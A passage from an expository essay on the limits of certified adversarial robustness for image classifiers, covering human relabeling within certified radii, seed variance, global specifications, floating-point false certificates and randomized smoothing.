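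*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) shows that the assumption already fails for handwritten digits at radii that researchers have used. Tramèr and colleagues altered images of digits within an l-infinity ball so that people would read them as something else. People gave a new label to 21% of the images at radius 0.3 and 37% at radius 0.4. When the researchers altered the images by hand, people relabeled 88% of them.

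A network with a certified accuracy of 87% agreed with people on only 63% of the altered images and 12% of the hand-made ones. People rejected the original label for 37% and 88% of these images, respectively. These shares match the network's rates of disagreement with people, so it seems to have kept the original label almost every time. Its certificates guarantee this behaviour, which was wrong by human judgement on the images whose original label people rejected. Training for a larger certified radius would make this problem worse.

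Perturbations can change the correct label of a photograph too, even though the usual radii are much smaller. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined small colour photos at radius 8/255. Of the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network, 727 no longer fitted their original label in a small human evaluation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score only about 90% on such images, so a network with 100% certified accuracy at this radius would have to disagree with people on some of them. Attacks on networks trained for robustness, like the one attacked here, tend to produce changes that fool people too. At the radius of 2/255 that some competition benchmarks use, such cases are probably much rarer, but I know of no count.

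### Harmless changes outside the ball

Many changes to an image that should not affect its label lie far outside any ball that a verifier can certify. Brightening every pixel of a 32 × 32 photo by 0.1 is a mild edit, but it moves the image by 5.5 in the l2 norm, eleven times the radius of 0.5 above. Slight rotations also move an image far outside the certified ball. Cullen and colleagues add that certified balls are often so small that invisible changes outside them could still alter the label.

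Verification over a ball is usually defended as a necessary test. A network that changes its answer when every pixel changes by an amount nobody can see has a fault, however it handles rotations. This defense works at small radii, where the true label stays the same. But it also implies that a counterexample is more informative than a certificate, because passing a necessary test doesn't establish that the network will handle anything else.

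Balls also give researchers a standard way to compare networks. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) concede that certificates around test images guarantee nothing about other balls, but argue that they help designers make such comparisons. Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that partial protection is still protection, but worry that the word "guarantee" leads users to neglect other defences. Stating the input set and the property alongside each number would address much of this worry, since it concerns how people present certificates.

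### Training again with another seed

A measure is useful only if the differences it detects are larger than the noise. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. They stopped each run once it reached 99.4% accuracy, then ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per query.

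| l-infinity radius | Average share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points. For ten networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation of the certified share was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius. Le and Cao compare these figures with the improvements that 11 papers on certified robustness reported without confidence intervals. The largest of those improvements was 9.85 points.

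The standard deviation of 28.9 points in the digit result makes the networks look more different than they are. The average share falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 of radius, so this deviation corresponds to safe radii that differ by roughly 0.001, or a seventh of the radius tested. The safe radii themselves would show much less variation. Le and Cao also used ordinary training, while many of the papers they surveyed used training designed for certification, which may produce less variation. Still, a paper that reports a gain of three points from one seed per method has not shown that its method is better.

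None of this weakens a certificate for a particular network, since the proof concerns those exact weights, but a retrained network needs new proofs. The seed with the most certificates on one set of images may also not have the most on new images. When Le and Cao split their 100 images into halves, the networks' results on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.966 for the digits but as little as 0.311 for Mars. Each half had 50 images, so chance may explain some of the weak correlation.

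### From listed inputs to all inputs

Verifying many inputs together can save time. BaVerLy, a tool built by Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, carries each ball separately to a middle layer of the network, merges balls whose hidden values are similar, and verifies each merged set once through the remaining layers. If the proof fails, the tool removes the ball that seems to have caused the failure and tries again with the rest. On average this was 2.3 times as fast as verifying the balls one by one, and in the best case it cut the time from 24 hours to 6.

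The result is still a list of certified balls. Earlier work by Fischer and colleagues goes a little further by storing verified regions of a middle layer as templates. If the hidden values for a new ball fall inside a template, the rest of the proof is already done. But preparing the templates takes hours, and each new ball still needs its own check. The need for separate checks matters because certified balls around training digits contained none of the test digits, as an earlier section described.

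A *global* specification covers the whole input space. If it requires any two inputs within distance r of each other to have the same label, the network must give every input the same label, because we can move from any input to any other in steps shorter than r, and the label can't change at any step. Boetius and Leue (2023) note this problem in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* and describe two remedies. One limits how much the scores may change, without referring to labels. The other adds an extra class that means "not robust here", which the network may use near boundaries and on meaningless noise.

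A third remedy is to require a stable label only where the network's confidence is high. The small network satisfies such a property over the entire plane, because changing each input by up to 0.1 cannot alter the label wherever the confidence is at least 55%. Such a change moves u by at most 0.2, and the confidence is below 55% wherever |u| is within 0.2 of the boundary at 1.5.

Real networks are much harder to verify, because every such query compares two runs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that earlier verifiers for this property handle at most tens of neurons, while tools that verify one ball handle thousands, and it presents a faster method. Even a global proof establishes only stability, so a network that always predicts A would pass.

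### From real numbers to running code

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. Suppose a program computes A's logit in the small network as ((h1 + 2²⁵) + 1.5) − 2²⁵. With real numbers, this equals 1.5 + h1. In the common 32-bit format, the numbers just above 2²⁵ are 4 apart, so at (1, 0) both additions round back to 2²⁵ and A's logit comes out as 0 instead of 2.5. B's logit is 2, so the program predicts B at a point of the diamond where we have proved that A has the larger logit.

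*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding can produce false certificates from real verifiers. How much this matters depends on who made the network. Murray searched for false certificates from a certifier that does its own arithmetic exactly. For three normally trained networks, he found them only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none for test images at the usual radii. He then added a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect afterwards, much as in the example above. The digit network still had 98.3% accuracy. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, but 24 of those certificates were false. For the photo network, 7.9% of the certificates were false.

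Murray corrects for rounding error by bounding it over the whole ball and subtracting the bound from the margin. This lowered the share of inputs that were both certified and correct from 95.4% to 95.2% on digits, and from 36.0% to 17.0% on photos. Running the network at higher precision raised the share on photos to 27.5%.

His proof assumes standard rounding, but actual hardware may also add numbers in an order that changes from run to run. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden parts that detect the precision or the order of addition and then change the predictions. None of the leading verifiers they tested caught every such network. Szász and colleagues think bound propagation can be made sound for deployed code if the order, precision and rounding are fixed and the verifier follows them exactly.

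Another approach is to verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11%, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest. One test concerns the activation x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003.

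Rounding also complicates the competition. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample can give different outputs on different hardware. Loosening the constraints slightly allows for this, but a query with no counterexample may then gain one, and a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. The 2026 organisers therefore fixed one software environment for checking counterexamples, though Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the answer in borderline cases still depends on the implementation.

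Ordinary programming errors can undermine a certificate more than rounding does. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler et al. (2025) found that an earlier certifier approved any input whose logits were all equal, at any radius, although a tie is the least stable output possible.

### Certificates from random noise

*Randomized smoothing* produces certificates of another kind. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Let p be a lower bound on the probability of the winning label and q an upper bound on the probability of any other. The label of this vote is then stable within an l2 radius of

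(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The method never looks inside the network, so it works with almost any design, and the runs can all happen in parallel.

The certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, not to the network. At the origin with σ = 0.5, the small network labels 96.6% of noisy copies A, so the vote is A with a certified radius of 0.91. With σ = 2, it labels 40% of them A and 60% B, so the vote is B with a certified radius of 0.49, even though the network predicts A at every point within that radius of the origin.

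These figures use exact probabilities. In practice, p and q are estimates from a finite sample, so each certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. At that level, 10,000 certificates could be expected to include up to 10 false ones. The sample size also limits the radius. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is about 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius only to about 4.3σ.
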